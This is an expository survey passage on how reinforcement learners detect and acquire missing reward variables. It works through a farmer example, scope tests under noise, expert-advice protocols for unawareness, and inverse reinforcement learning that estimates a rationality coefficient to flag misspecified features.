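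*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of error a bias floor. If a model has the wrong scopes, its error can't fall below this floor however many samples it gets, and only an exact factorization reduces the floor to zero. The survey's worked figures are for a model with no error in the reward but with scopes that are too small for how states change. The farmer's averages behave in the same way.

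### When a learner can do without the scope

A farmer who knows nothing about yields or newspapers could average the reward for each action. She would find 3 for spraying and 6 for not spraying, and would choose correctly without learning what her reward depends on. Programs for *bandit* problems, which are named after slot machines, work this way. They try each option often enough to see which has the highest average reward. Averaging is enough if the same few options come up every year under the same conditions and a bad choice does little harm.

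However, the two averages are right only for the average season. In the original barley problem, the chance that spraying leads to bad press is 0.5 if the neighbours are concerned and 0.01 if they are not. If they are concerned in four seasons out of five, the overall chance is still about 0.4. Spraying is then worth $9 - 7.5 = 1.5$ in a concerned season and $9 - 0.15 = 8.85$ in an unconcerned one. A farmer who goes by the overall averages never sprays, so she misses a gain of 2.85 in each unconcerned season. She could keep separate averages for the two kinds of season, but only if she has thought to check whether the neighbours are concerned.

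Keeping separate averages also takes more trials as the options multiply. Five yes-or-no decisions make 32 combinations, and each needs its own trials. A farmer with the scope {GoodYield, BadPress} has a reward table with only four entries, and she can use any season to help fill it in, whatever decisions she made. She still has to learn how each decision affects the yield and the press, but she can use the same reward table for every combination.

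Knowing the scope helps most when conditions change. If the local paper closes, the farmer who knows the scope can work out at once that spraying is now worth 9, and start spraying again. On a new farm where spraying leads to bad press only one time in ten, she can predict a reward of $9 - 1.5 = 7.5$ before she sprays. The farmer with the two averages still relies on her old values of 3 and 6, which are misleading until she has enough new seasons to outweigh the old ones.

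### Noise

Suppose now that luck moves the reward itself up or down by about 1 each season. Two seasons then hardly ever have exactly the same reward, so the contradiction test refutes every scope, including the true one. The farmer would keep asking the expert for variables until there were none left to name.

The natural fix is to check whether rewards in matching seasons vary more than luck can explain. Among sprayed good harvests, bad press alone produces a variance of $15^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 54$. If the farmer knows that luck contributes a variance of 1, she will easily notice a total of 55. If she knows that luck has a standard deviation of 10, the total is 154 instead of the 100 that luck alone would produce, and she needs roughly thirty such harvests before the excess reaches two standard errors. If she doesn't know how much luck varies, she can attribute any total to luck.

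She might look at the pattern of her rewards instead. Two clusters, one near 10 and one near −5, suggest a hidden yes-or-no variable, but they could also come from a lottery. If the landlord drew lots each autumn and took 15 off her bonus in 40 per cent of sprayed seasons, her accounts would look the same. Unless she observes something that correlates with the bad press, the two explanations make identical predictions.

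The farmer can observe her own spraying, which correlates with the missing variable. The rewards for her unsprayed good harvests are all close to 10, while those for the sprayed ones average 4. With twenty of each, the gap of 6 is more than three and a half standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. She doesn't need to know the noise level in advance, because she can estimate it from the same data. Unexplained variation therefore points to a missing variable when the agent knows how much noise to expect, or when its prediction errors vary with something it can observe.

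*Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, by Aviv Rosenberg and Yishay Mansour, makes a formal test out of the second situation. If a set of variables $Z$ already contains everything the reward depends on, then looking at more variables shouldn't change the average reward. Let $Z'$ be another set of the same size, and let $v$ be a combination of values for all the variables in $Z$ and $Z'$ together. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learner keeps $Z$ as a candidate only if

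$$\left|\,\bar r_{Z \cup Z'}(v) - \bar r_{Z}(v[Z])\,\right| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{18\,c_t}{N(v)}}$$

for every such $Z'$ and $v$. Here $\bar r$ is an average of past rewards, $N(v)$ is the number of times the combination $v$ has occurred, and $c_t$ is a term that grows with the logarithm of time. The right-hand side shrinks as cases accumulate, so the learner tolerates large differences early on and only small ones later. With high probability it never discards the true scope. The exact level of the noise doesn't matter, but its range does, since the formula relies on rewards having a known minimum and maximum.

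The guarantee requires many observations. On the farm, the average reward is 6.4 for all good yields and 10 for the unsprayed ones, a difference of 0.144 when the scale from −15 to 10 is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With 95 per cent confidence and a problem this small, the inequality fails only after about 64,000 unsprayed good harvests, which takes more than 200,000 seasons. The constants come from a proof that has to cover the worst case, and an ordinary significance test would detect the difference within decades. If rewards are assumed to be deterministic, five harvests are usually enough.

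Noise also changes what counts as a correct scope. If the reward may be random and may depend on actions, as in Rosenberg and Mansour's setting, a farmer who knows nothing about the press can settle on {GoodYield, Spray}. She learns rewards of 4 and −6 for good and poor yields with spraying, and 10 and 0 without, so she correctly predicts average rewards of 3 with spraying and 6 without. No further data will refute this scope while conditions stay the same, although spraying is only a proxy for the press. The agents of Innes and Lascarides can't make this substitution because their rewards depend only on outcomes, so they have to keep looking until they find the missing outcome.

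### Drift and hidden state

Rewards can also change slowly. Suppose the farmer gets used to success, so that each good harvest gives her 0.2 less reward than the last. The rewards from any two good harvests now contradict each other, and the expert can't name a variable that explains why. The farmer could compare only harvests close together in time and ignore differences in reward smaller than 1. She would still notice bad press, which changes the reward by 15.

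This protects her from false alarms but also hides any missing variable that changes slowly. If the neighbours become a little less friendly every year, her rewards decline just as they would if her own pleasure were fading, so she can't tell from the rewards alone which is happening. She would have to observe something else, such as how often people stop to talk to her, and see whether her rewards recover when people start stopping more often again.

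Sometimes the missing variable is a past event. If anger about pesticide lasts for a year, a farmer's reward this season depends partly on whether she sprayed last season. Two seasons that look identical may therefore have different rewards. She knows what she did last season but has left it out of her description of the present. Innes and Lascarides note that missing variables can similarly affect transitions between states, so that, as far as the agent can see, the next state may no longer depend only on the current state and action. An agent could therefore find signs of a missing variable in its transitions as well as in its rewards.

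### Splitting states that look alike

Programs that detect when they are treating different situations as the same are older than the work on unawareness. In 1991 David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling published the G algorithm, for agents whose input is a long string of bits. The program starts by treating all inputs as a single state. For each bit, it compares the rewards and later values recorded when the bit was on with those recorded when it was off. If a statistical test finds a significant difference, the program splits the state in two and repeats the procedure in each half. The result is a decision tree that tests only the bits that seem to matter.

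Testing one bit at a time can miss bits whose effects on the reward depend on each other. Suppose the reward is high when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half of the time. The average reward is then the same whether the first switch is on or off, and the same is true of the second, so neither looks relevant. Rosenberg and Mansour avoid this problem by comparing averages over several variables at once, but the number of comparisons then grows quickly.

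Andrew McCallum extended the idea in his 1996 doctoral thesis at the University of Rochester. His program can also split a state according to earlier observations and actions, so it could discover that last year's spraying matters this year. Innes and Lascarides describe this as refining an existing state space, and distinguish it from overcoming unawareness. The program can only draw distinctions using the inputs and memories it has. If none of them contains information about the newspapers, then however odd the rewards look, the program cannot split a state according to what the newspapers report.

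Later methods for factored problems use similar trees. *Learning Efficient Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) outlines a scheme that treats each state as a set of attributes and the reward as a label, then grows a tree to predict the label. The variables tested in the tree are the program's estimate of the reward's scope. Innes and Lascarides also store the reward as a tree in their sequential version, and their agent asks the expert when an update to the tree fails.

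### How much data it takes to learn a scope

In large systems, a learner needs far less data when scopes are small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of a system with two actions and 100 components, each with ten possible states, which makes $2 \times 10^{100}$ combinations of state and action. If each component depends on only one other, the learner has to estimate 2,000 cases, and if each depends on three, 200,000. Leaving out a variable that matters reduces the number of cases by a factor of ten in this example, but it raises the error floor.

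A learner also needs less data if it knows that the reward is a sum. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) deals with rewards that are sums of small functions, where the learner knows each function's scope but never sees its separate value. The farmer's reward has this form. Once she has seen 10 for a good yield without bad press, 0 for a poor yield without bad press and −5 for a good yield with bad press, she can predict $0 + (-5) - 10 = -15$ for a poor yield with bad press. If she then received a different reward in that case, she would know that her assumptions were wrong without waiting for two matching seasons.

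When the learner doesn't know the scopes, the best general guarantee appears to be the one that Rosenberg and Mansour proved. They measure *regret*, the total reward that the learner loses over $T$ steps compared with the optimal policy. Their algorithm keeps every scope that has passed the test so far, and acts on the most favourable model that these scopes allow. Apart from constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

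$$\binom{n}{m}\, d\, D\, \sqrt{W L^2\, T}.$$

There are $n$ variables, including actions. Of these, $d$ describe the state, and no scope contains more than $m$ variables. $W$ is the largest number of values that one variable can take, and $L$ is the largest number of joint values for $m$ variables. The diameter $D$ is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Since regret grows with the square root of $T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

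An earlier bound, for learners that know the scopes, is smaller by a factor of $\binom{n}{m}\sqrt{L}$. With fourteen two-valued variables and scopes of up to five, that factor is $2{,}002 \times 5.7$, or about 11,300. To guarantee the same average loss, a learner that doesn't know the scopes would need more steps by the square of that factor, or nearly 130 million times as many. Both figures compare upper bounds, so real learners may do far better. Rosenberg and Mansour think that a better method could remove the $\sqrt{L}$, and they leave open whether the larger term is necessary. They prove that regret must grow exponentially with the size of the scopes, even for a learner that knows them.

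The paper's experiment is much more encouraging than the bound. The algorithm must decide which server to restart in a ring of four, where a failing server makes its neighbours more likely to fail. It eliminated the wrong scopes and had about the same regret as an algorithm that knew the structure from the start. But with four servers and scopes of three, there are few wrong scopes to eliminate, so the result is weak evidence about problems with hundreds of variables.

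A learner can't always choose its own data. The farmer might have only the records of a predecessor who always sprayed, and want to know what would happen if she stopped. *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics* (2015) presents G-SCOPE, an algorithm for such questions that builds the scopes of the state variables step by step from records of an existing policy. It needed far less data than methods that don't model the environment. But the predecessor's records contain no unsprayed season to compare with the others, and when the rewards were noisy, that comparison revealed the missing variable.

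All these methods begin with a list of variables. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) belongs to a line of research that tries to learn the list too. Its method looks for the parts of an image that an agent can control independently. With a camera over the fields, such a program might find variables for the tractor and the sprayer, but it would have more difficulty finding one for the local paper.

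## Asking an expert which variable is missing

The farmer can infer from two matching seasons with different rewards that her scope is too small. But if she is unaware of the missing variable, she can't find it by going through the variables she knows, so in the models of Innes and colleagues she has to ask someone.

### Why more seasons may not supply the concept

These models assume that an agent can't observe a variable it is unaware of, so bad press changes the farmer's reward without changing anything else she records. Over more seasons she can become surer that something is missing, and even that it has to do with spraying, but she never learns from them that the missing variable is bad press. Innes and colleagues likewise argue that a farmer in the original barley problem is unlikely to arrive at the idea of fungus or fungicide just by planting more barley.

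This is an assumption of the models, not a result. A real farmer might see the article on someone's kitchen table and work out the rest. Innes and Lascarides acknowledge that a similar assumption about actions can fail, since an agent may lean on a button without knowing it is part of the task. Their simulations therefore show how an expert can help an agent that cannot discover variables alone, but they are not evidence of how often exploration fails outside a simulation.

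The farmer could also invent a placeholder, a hidden yes-or-no variable that is on in the bad seasons. Some statistical models do this, with no limit on the number of hidden variables. Innes and Lascarides object that such a variable has no meaning the agent could use to justify a decision or ask for help. The farmer also couldn't predict that the variable would stay off once the local paper closes.

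### Four seasons with an expert

To see how the expert helps, take the version of the farm where the neighbours are sometimes concerned about pesticide. Spraying is worth 1.5 on average in a concerned season and 8.85 in an unconcerned one, and not spraying is worth 6 in both. The farmer knows both actions but only one variable, GoodYield. The expert knows all the variables. Here is an invented run:

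| Season | LocalConcern | Action | GoodYield | BadPress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Spray | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Don't spray | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Spray | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | Spray | 1 | 1 | −5 |

In Innes and Lascarides's setup, the expert mostly lets the agent learn by itself, and answers a question with just enough information to resolve it. The expert doesn't explain the whole problem before the first season, because human teachers can rarely list everything they know, although they can often say what went wrong in a particular case.

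### Advice that another action was better

The expert offers advice without being asked only when the agent is doing badly. In the one-shot version, he speaks when four conditions hold:

- A minimum number of trials has passed since his last advice, at time $t'$.
- The agent's average loss since then is above his tolerance $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{t-t'}\sum_{i=t'}^{t}\Big[EU(\pi_+(b_i)\mid b_i) - EU(a_i\mid b_i)\Big] > \tau,$$

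where $b_i$ is the situation before the agent acts, $a_i$ is what it does, and $\pi_+$ is the optimal policy.

- The agent's latest reward is no higher than the average reward for the action it took.
- A better action exists. If there are several, he recommends one that introduces as few new action variables as possible.

Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and the expert may speak after any season. In season 1 the farmer loses $6 - 1.5 = 4.5$ on average by spraying, and her reward of 0 is below 1.5. The expert therefore tells her that not spraying would have been better last season. If she had received 10 by luck, he would have said nothing, even though spraying was just as bad a decision.

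The third condition lets the farmer be certain that a better outcome than hers is possible. The better action has a higher average reward than the action she took, whose average is at least as high as the reward she received. So the better action's average is higher than her reward, which is possible only if at least one of its outcomes is too.

In the sequential version, the expert compares the agent's total reward per episode with the optimal one. He also steps in if an episode has lasted too long (more than 50 steps in the experiments), because an agent that lacks an action may never finish. In one test problem, a robot must bring its owner coffee but at first knows only how to move. Its first episode can't end until someone tells it about buying and delivering coffee. The 2018 model measures tolerance differently, by the fraction of the agent's actions that were not the best available,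 so a small mistake counts as much as a disastrous one.

Unrequested advice can also reveal variables that the farmer would never notice from her rewards alone, such as the skylarks on an unplanted strip. If the expert recommends leaving a strip unplanted and she tries it, her reward is higher than the variables in her scope can explain, so she has a reason to ask why.

### What "last season" means

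To be exact, the expert would have to describe last season in full before saying which action was better in it. That could take many words the farmer doesn't know. In the original barley problem, five variables are observable before the agent acts, but the agent starts with only soil type and precipitation, so a full description would introduce temperature, insect prevalence and local concern all at once.

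He could mention only the variables she knows, but then he might say something false. On the small farm, she knows of nothing that varies before she acts, so after season 2 he could say only "it is better to spray". If the neighbours are concerned in four seasons out of five, that advice is wrong on average, because always spraying is worth 2.97 per season and never spraying is worth 6.

Innes and Lascarides solve this with a deliberately ambiguous term. The expert uses "last season" to mean the actual season, with all its variables, but the farmer takes it to mean any season that looks the same to her. His statement is true on his reading, and he doesn't have to introduce a new variable.

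After getting the advice, the farmer permanently records that a better outcome was possible. By default, she also acts on her own reading of the advice, whatever her data suggest. Because every season looks the same to her before she acts, she concludes that she should never spray.

### When two pieces of advice conflict

In season 2 the neighbours are unconcerned, and the farmer follows the advice and doesn't spray. This leaves her $8.85 - 6 = 2.85$ worse off on average. The harvest is poor, so the expert tells her afterwards that spraying would have been better that season. As she sees it, he has now recommended both actions for the same situation.

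Because she knows he is truthful, she can infer that the two seasons differed in some way she can't see. She asks what it was. In the papers' notation, where $?\lambda X$ means "for which $X$ is this true?" and $\mathcal{X}_+$ is the set of all variables in the true problem, the question is

$$?\lambda X\,\big(X \in \mathcal{X}_+ \wedge s_1[X] \neq s_2[X]\big).$$

The expert answers that the neighbours' concern was different. The agent adds LocalConcern to her variables and can observe it from then on. She also gives up her default readings of both pieces of advice. In the one-shot version, the answer also implies that concern influences, directly or through other variables, a variable in the true scope of her reward, though concern itself is not in that scope.

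This part of the protocol depends on the expert giving both pieces of advice. If the farmer had sprayed in season 2, she would have chosen correctly, and there would have been no conflict to ask about.

### Asking what else the reward depends on

With the old advice gone, the farmer goes back to her own calculation and sprays in seasons 3 and 4. Both harvests are good, but one brings 10 and the other −5. These rewards refute {GoodYield}, so she asks which other variable is in the true scope:

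$$?\lambda X\,\big(X \in \text{scope}_+(R) \wedge X \neq \text{GoodYield}\big).$$

The expert replies that bad press matters, so the agent adds BadPress to her variables and to the scope of her reward, which is now {GoodYield, BadPress}. The expert may also point out that it would have been better not to spray in season 4. This time the agent's default reading will be correct, because she can see when the neighbours are concerned.

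By season 4 the farmer already knew about LocalConcern, and it differed between the two harvests, so she could have guessed that she minds upsetting her neighbours. In the 2018 model, the agent asks the expert even when a variable it knows would account for the difference in reward. A guess might be wrong, and the agent would then need a way to remove variables from the scope.

Anyone implementing the protocol has to keep the two questions apart. In the preprint of *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, line 6 of Algorithm 2 cites the question about what differed between two situations, but the text describes the question about the scope. Line 7 then adds the answer to the scope. A programmer who followed line 6 as printed could therefore add LocalConcern to the farmer's reward function, the kind of error the protocol should prevent.

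### Asking what a variable affects

In the one-shot version, the agent can also ask what a variable affects. Suppose the farmer had stopped spraying after season 2, so no reward ever surprised her. She records the neighbours' concern every year and finds that it is unrelated to her yield, but she knows it must influence something she cares about. Once she has discarded every causal structure in which concern has an effect, she asks the expert what it affects, and the expert answers, "Bad press".

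She has now heard of bad press without learning that she cares about it. In her model, every variable outside the scope must affect some other variable. Bad press can't affect the neighbours' concern, which comes before the spraying decision, so she would have to assume, wrongly, that it affects the yield. If her data ruled this out and she asked the expert which variable bad press affects, the expert couldn't truthfully name one, because bad press affects only her reward. The next time she sprays and gets a reward she can't explain, she will ask about the scope and can then correct the model.

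### Incomplete answers

The expert's answers are true but may be incomplete, as when he names bad press and leaves out fungus. In the 2018 model, each of his messages may contain at most one word that the agent might not know. This limit saves the expert time and keeps the agent's calculations manageable. In a problem with 21 variables, one variable has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sets of direct causes, and adding several new variables at once would multiply the ways of fitting them into the model.

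The agent has to keep what follows from an answer separate from what it merely assumes until it learns more:

| What the expert says | What the farmer keeps permanently | What she assumes by default |
|---|---|---|
| Not spraying would have been better last season | An outcome with a higher reward was possible | Not spraying is better whenever things look the same |
| The neighbours' concern was different | Concern is a relevant variable | No other unknown variable matters |
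| You care about bad press | Bad press is in the scope | The scope contains nothing else she hasn't heard of |
| Concern affects bad press | Concern is a direct cause of bad press | No further effects without evidence |

The expert's choice among true answers can matter a lot. Suppose fungus is in the true scope but was absent in both season 3 and season 4, and the expert answers "fungus". The farmer never recorded whether fungus was present in those seasons. She can therefore suppose that season 4 had it and season 3 didn't, and conclude that fungus lowers her reward by 15. Her new scope, {GoodYield, Fungus}, fits all her rewards. It stops fitting them only after she has had two good harvests in which she observed no fungus, one with bad press and one without.

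Innes and colleagues reduce this risk with a rule for choosing between answers. The expert prefers to name a missing variable whose value changed between the latest trial and an earlier one that otherwise matched but had a different reward. For seasons 3 and 4, this rule selects bad press. The expert also lists any variables in the scope that he knows the agent has heard of, since mentioning them adds little to the agent's burden.

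### What the theorems guarantee

For the sequential version, Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's loss eventually settles within the expert's tolerance:

$$\text{Err}(0,t) \to c, \qquad c \le \tau.$$

Here $\text{Err}(0,t)$ is the gap between the expected total reward of the optimal policy and the agent's average total reward per episode so far, with later rewards counting for less. (The theorem itself has $c < \tau$, but the lemmas behind it give $c \le \tau$.) The conditions are as follows:

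- The optimal policy always brings an episode to an end.
- The agent's initial variables, actions and scope may be incomplete but contain nothing wrong.
- The agent and the expert follow the protocol.
- Every variable matters to the optimal policy. That is, for each variable there are two states that differ only in that variable and have different best actions.

In the one-shot version, the corresponding theorem is that the policy error converges to some $c \le \tau$. The theorem holds even if some variables don't matter to the policy, but only if the agent never discards a candidate causal structure, since it might discard the true one.

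Roughly, both results hold because there are only finitely many actions and variables to reveal. The expert keeps giving advice as long as the loss stays above $\tau$. The expert may name a new action, or the advice may conflict with earlier advice and lead to a question that reveals a new variable. Once the agent knows enough actions and variables, it can follow the advice without misreading it.

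An agent can satisfy a bound of $\tau$ and still leave a lot undiscovered. If the neighbours are concerned in four seasons out of five, the best policy is to spray only when they are not, which is worth $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 8.85 = 6.57$ per season. Never spraying is worth 6, a loss of 0.57 per season. With a tolerance of 1, the theorem allows the farmer to accept that loss every season, never spraying again and never hearing about the neighbours' concern. In one of the simulations, a tolerant expert likewise never told the coffee robot that it could pick up an umbrella.

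The condition that every variable must matter to the policy is strong, because a variable can affect the reward without changing the best action. If the farm is modelled as a sequence of seasons, last year's bad press might have no effect on whether to spray this year. Two states that differ only in last year's press would then have the same best action, so the condition would fail even though the farmer hates bad press. The separate lemma about the reward function would still apply, and she would learn that bad press lowers her reward if she kept spraying now and then.

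Exploration makes the sequential bound harder to interpret because the bound applies to the rewards the agent actually receives. A farmer who knew everything but still chose at random in a tenth of her seasons would choose wrongly in one season out of twenty and lose about 0.21 per season on average. Her average loss would never fall within a tolerance of 0.1, so it is safer to apply the bound to the policy she has learned and count the losses from exploration separately.

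The one-shot theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments in the same paper, because the agent in them discarded any set of causes whose score was less than a thousandth of the best set's. Keeping every set was impractical in the largest problem, which had 36 variables, since each variable could have up to $2^{35}$ (about 34 billion) possible sets of direct causes. The simulated agents still reached near-optimal policies, which suggests that discarding sets did little harm in those problems. Neither theorem gives the time needed for convergence.

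### If the expert is less than perfect

The expert in these models never makes a mistake, and the protocol cannot recover from one. The farmer keeps the expert's answers permanently, so if he wrongly tells her that she cares about the phase of the moon, the moon stays in her scope. An expert who is wrong in 5 per cent of his answers has about a 40 per cent chance of giving at least one wrong answer in ten. An irrelevant variable only slows learning, but bad advice about actions does more damage. The agent follows its default reading of the advice even against its own data, so a farmer mistakenly told that spraying is better would keep spraying until later advice contradicted it.

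The expert's mistakes also make the farmer's inferences unreliable. When two pieces of advice conflict, she concludes that she is unaware of something. But if the expert can be wrong, he may have changed his mind, and asking what differed between the two seasons may not help. She would need to weigh the chance of an error against the chance of a missing variable, much as a farmer with noisy rewards has to decide whether she has been unlucky.

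It is not enough for the expert to be honest either. A pesticide dealer who is asked what else the farmer cares about could truthfully answer "fungus" to keep her from thinking about the newspapers. Innes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the expert is cooperative.

It is also hard to find a person who knows as much as the expert. He has to know the optimal policy and how much the farmer loses by departing from it to apply his rule for speaking up. On a farm this small, such a person could say, "Spray only when the neighbours aren't concerned", and save her four seasons. The protocol makes more sense in large problems, where the best policy is too long to state. But a human expert in a large problem probably couldn't calculate the farmer's loss and would have to estimate it roughly. The theorems don't cover an expert who does this, although his advice might still be useful.

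Because the formal language is shared, the farmer also doesn't have to learn what a term covers. Once she has heard "bad press", she can recognize it in every later season without error. In practice, a person would have to learn whether a sarcastic column counts, and a robot would have to learn what a newspaper is.

Finally, the scope can only grow. This works because the agent starts with no wrong variables and the expert never adds one. Real people, however, start with wrong variables and stop caring about things. A farmer who no longer minds the newspapers would need to remove BadPress from her scope, or at least set its effect to zero, but the protocol only lets her ask for variables to add.

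Innes and Lascarides mention several of these limits. They propose letting the expert be fallible, letting the agent ask about causal structure, and using patterns in the agent's model as clues to where a hidden variable might be. They leave open how an agent should ration its questions if each one carries a penalty.

### Discovering actions without an expert

An earlier model, from *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010), has no expert. Its agent doesn't know all its possible actions but knows that it may be missing some. It has a special *explore* action, which leaves the state as it is but may reveal a new action. For the farmer, this could mean spending a day thinking about what else she might do with her land. A day that produces an idea has a higher reward than one that doesn't.

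A function $D(j,t)$ gives the probability that the agent discovers something on its $t$-th attempt, after $t-1$ failures, if $j$ actions remain to be found. How this probability changes with $t$ depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as she rules out places. Each failure to find a mathematical proof may instead make the searcher less hopeful, because the proof might not exist. If each attempt is an independent random test, the probability stays the same.

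Whether the agent can learn to act almost optimally depends on these probabilities. If they are too low, it can't. If they are somewhat higher, it can, but it may take exponentially long, and if they are high enough, polynomial time is sufficient. A small calculation shows why. With one action left to find, the probability of never finding it is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1 - D(1,t)\big).$$

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, this product is zero, and 29 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of finding the action. But if the chance on attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, the product is 1/2, so half of such agents would never find the action.

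Halpern and colleagues also show that when learning is impossible, knowing the number of actions doesn't help. A mathematician may know that exactly one proof is missing and that it would be enormously valuable, and still never find it. When learning is possible, their algorithm, URMAX, works without being given the number of actions. It adapts an older method, RMAX, which assumes the highest possible reward for anything the agent hasn't tried often enough, giving the agent a reason to try it.

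Halpern and colleagues think unawareness of states causes no major problem, because an agent that reaches a new state can add it to its list. Their model treats each state as a single unit, so a good harvest with bad press would strike the farmer as something new. In the models of Innes and Lascarides, it looks to her exactly like any other good harvest. In the earlier model, she learns a reward for each transition between whole states, so the question of which variables her reward depends on doesn't arise.

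*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) applies the approach to a humanoid robot that learns to walk. Dividing continuous movement into fine steps creates an enormous number of possible actions, only a few of which are interesting. The paper treats the robot as unaware of which ones those are. Random search suits this problem because the robot can try out movements without knowing their names. It would help the farmer less, because she could think of many new things to do with her fields and still not learn that newspapers matter to her. Innes and Lascarides point out that the earlier model deliberately leaves open how discovery happens, and the dialogue with the expert is one way it can happen.

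### Learning what a new word refers to

Later work from Lascarides's group in Edinburgh addresses some of what the formal language leaves out. Mattias Appelgren and Lascarides studied robots that learn a task from a teacher's corrections. Their 2021 paper on learning from imperfect corrections is directly relevant to the assumption that the expert never errs. Rimvydas Rubavicius and Lascarides studied how a robot can connect unfamiliar words to objects when a speaker uses complex descriptions to pick the objects out.

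In *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2023) use a teacher's general statements about kinds of things to introduce visual concepts that the learner had not foreseen. For example, a farmer might tell a robot that barley has longer bristles than wheat. *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (2024) extends this conversational approach to an ontology, the set of kinds and parts the learner uses to describe what it sees.

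These systems address how a learner learns to recognize what a new word refers to, which the farmer in the earlier models can do as soon as she hears it. A robot that had learned the concept of bad press from conversation would still not know that its reward depends on bad press. It would need surprising rewards, or an explicit statement from the person it works for, before adding bad press to the scope.

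*InterPreT* (2024) uses a language model, GPT-4, to turn a person's comments into new concepts for a robot. Each concept is a short program that checks whether something is true. The person can correct it later, whereas in the expert protocol a variable's meaning is fixed from the start. For the farmer, "bad press" might begin as a program that searches the newspaper for the farm's name. If she objected that one article was full of praise, the program would also have to check the tone. The system uses these concepts to learn rules about what each action does, but the rules are deterministic, so they couldn't represent that spraying leads to bad press in only some seasons.

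## Noticing and learning a missing feature from human behaviour

In the earlier sections, the farmer gets a number every autumn and can ask an expert what it depends on. A robot that works for her may have neither. It then has to infer her reward only from her behaviour, such as which fields she sprays or how she pushes its arm when it does something wrong. Its list of things she might care about may also leave out something that matters to her.

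### A linear reward and a noisy chooser

Most methods start with a list of *features*, which are numerical functions of the state, such as the distance between a cup and a table. They assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$R_w(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_d\,\phi_d(\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is an option the person could choose, often a movement from start to finish. The number $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the value of feature $i$ for that option, and $w_i$ is its weight. The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights. The farmer's reward has this form, with a weight of 10 on GoodYield and −15 on BadPress.

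People don't always choose what they like best, so the robot also needs a model of their mistakes. The usual model makes better options exponentially more likely:

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R_w(\xi')}}.$$

The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ determines how reliably the person chooses the better option. If one of two options has a reward higher by 1, the person picks it with probability 0.5 when $\beta$ is 0, 0.73 when $\beta$ is 1, and 0.993 when $\beta$ is 5. Inferring the weights from the person's choices is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

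Doubling all the weights and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability in this model unchanged. $\beta$ can therefore be interpreted only if the overall size of the weights is fixed, usually by making their squares add up to 1.

### Reading a low beta as a warning

Many methods fix $\beta$ in advance. The robot then looks for the weights that fit best, even if none of them fit well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate $\beta$ together with the weights:

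$$P(w, \beta \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid w, \beta)\, P(w, \beta).$$

If some weights make the person's choices look sensible, those weights and a high $\beta$ become probable together. If no weights do, low values of $\beta$ become more probable, and the robot has reason to suspect that its features can't explain the person's behaviour.

In a small invented example, a robot knows a single feature, the length of a path. A person crosses a room six times, each time choosing between a 1 m path and a 2 m path. She takes the long path the three times there is a laptop on the short one, and the short path the three times there is no laptop. The robot considers two possible weights on length, +1 (she likes long paths) and −1 (she dislikes them), and three possible values of $\beta$, 0, 1 and 5. It starts with all six combinations equally likely.

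As far as the robot can tell, she has chosen each length three times. With $\beta = 0$, the probability of her six choices is $0.5^6 \approx 0.0156$. With $\beta = 1$ it is $0.731^3 \times 0.269^3 \approx 0.0076$, and with $\beta = 5$ it is about 0.0000003. These figures are the same for both weights. Dividing each by their sum gives the posterior probabilities in the middle column:

| $\beta$ | After all six choices | After the three laptop choices only |
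|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | almost 0 | 0.60 |

After six choices, the most probable $\beta$ is 0 whichever weight the robot assumes. Bobu and colleagues' robot can raise a flag when the most probable $\beta$ is below a set threshold for every possible set of weights, as it is here.

The three laptop choices alone would not have given the robot any reason for doubt, because a liking for long paths explains them well. The robot would have given a probability of 0.91 to the wrong weight, +1, and 0.60 to the highest value of $\beta$. It also needs to see her take the short path, much as the farmer needed a second good harvest with a different reward.

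A robot with $\beta$ fixed at 5 would handle the six choices badly, because each long choice would multiply the odds that she likes long paths by $e^5 \approx 148$ and each short choice would divide them by the same amount. Its estimate of her preference would swing back and forth for as long as it watched.

Suppose the robot also has a second feature, which is 1 if the path passes the laptop and 0 if it doesn't. If she minds the laptop twice as much as an extra metre, the weights are about −0.89 for the laptop and −0.45 for length. All six of her choices are then the better ones, so the same behaviour no longer looks random. With these weights, the posterior for $\beta$ is 0.89 on 5, 0.08 on 1 and 0.03 on 0.

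### Tests with people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a goal that none of the features described, the robot assigned the most probability to the lowest values of $\beta$ and favoured no set of weights.

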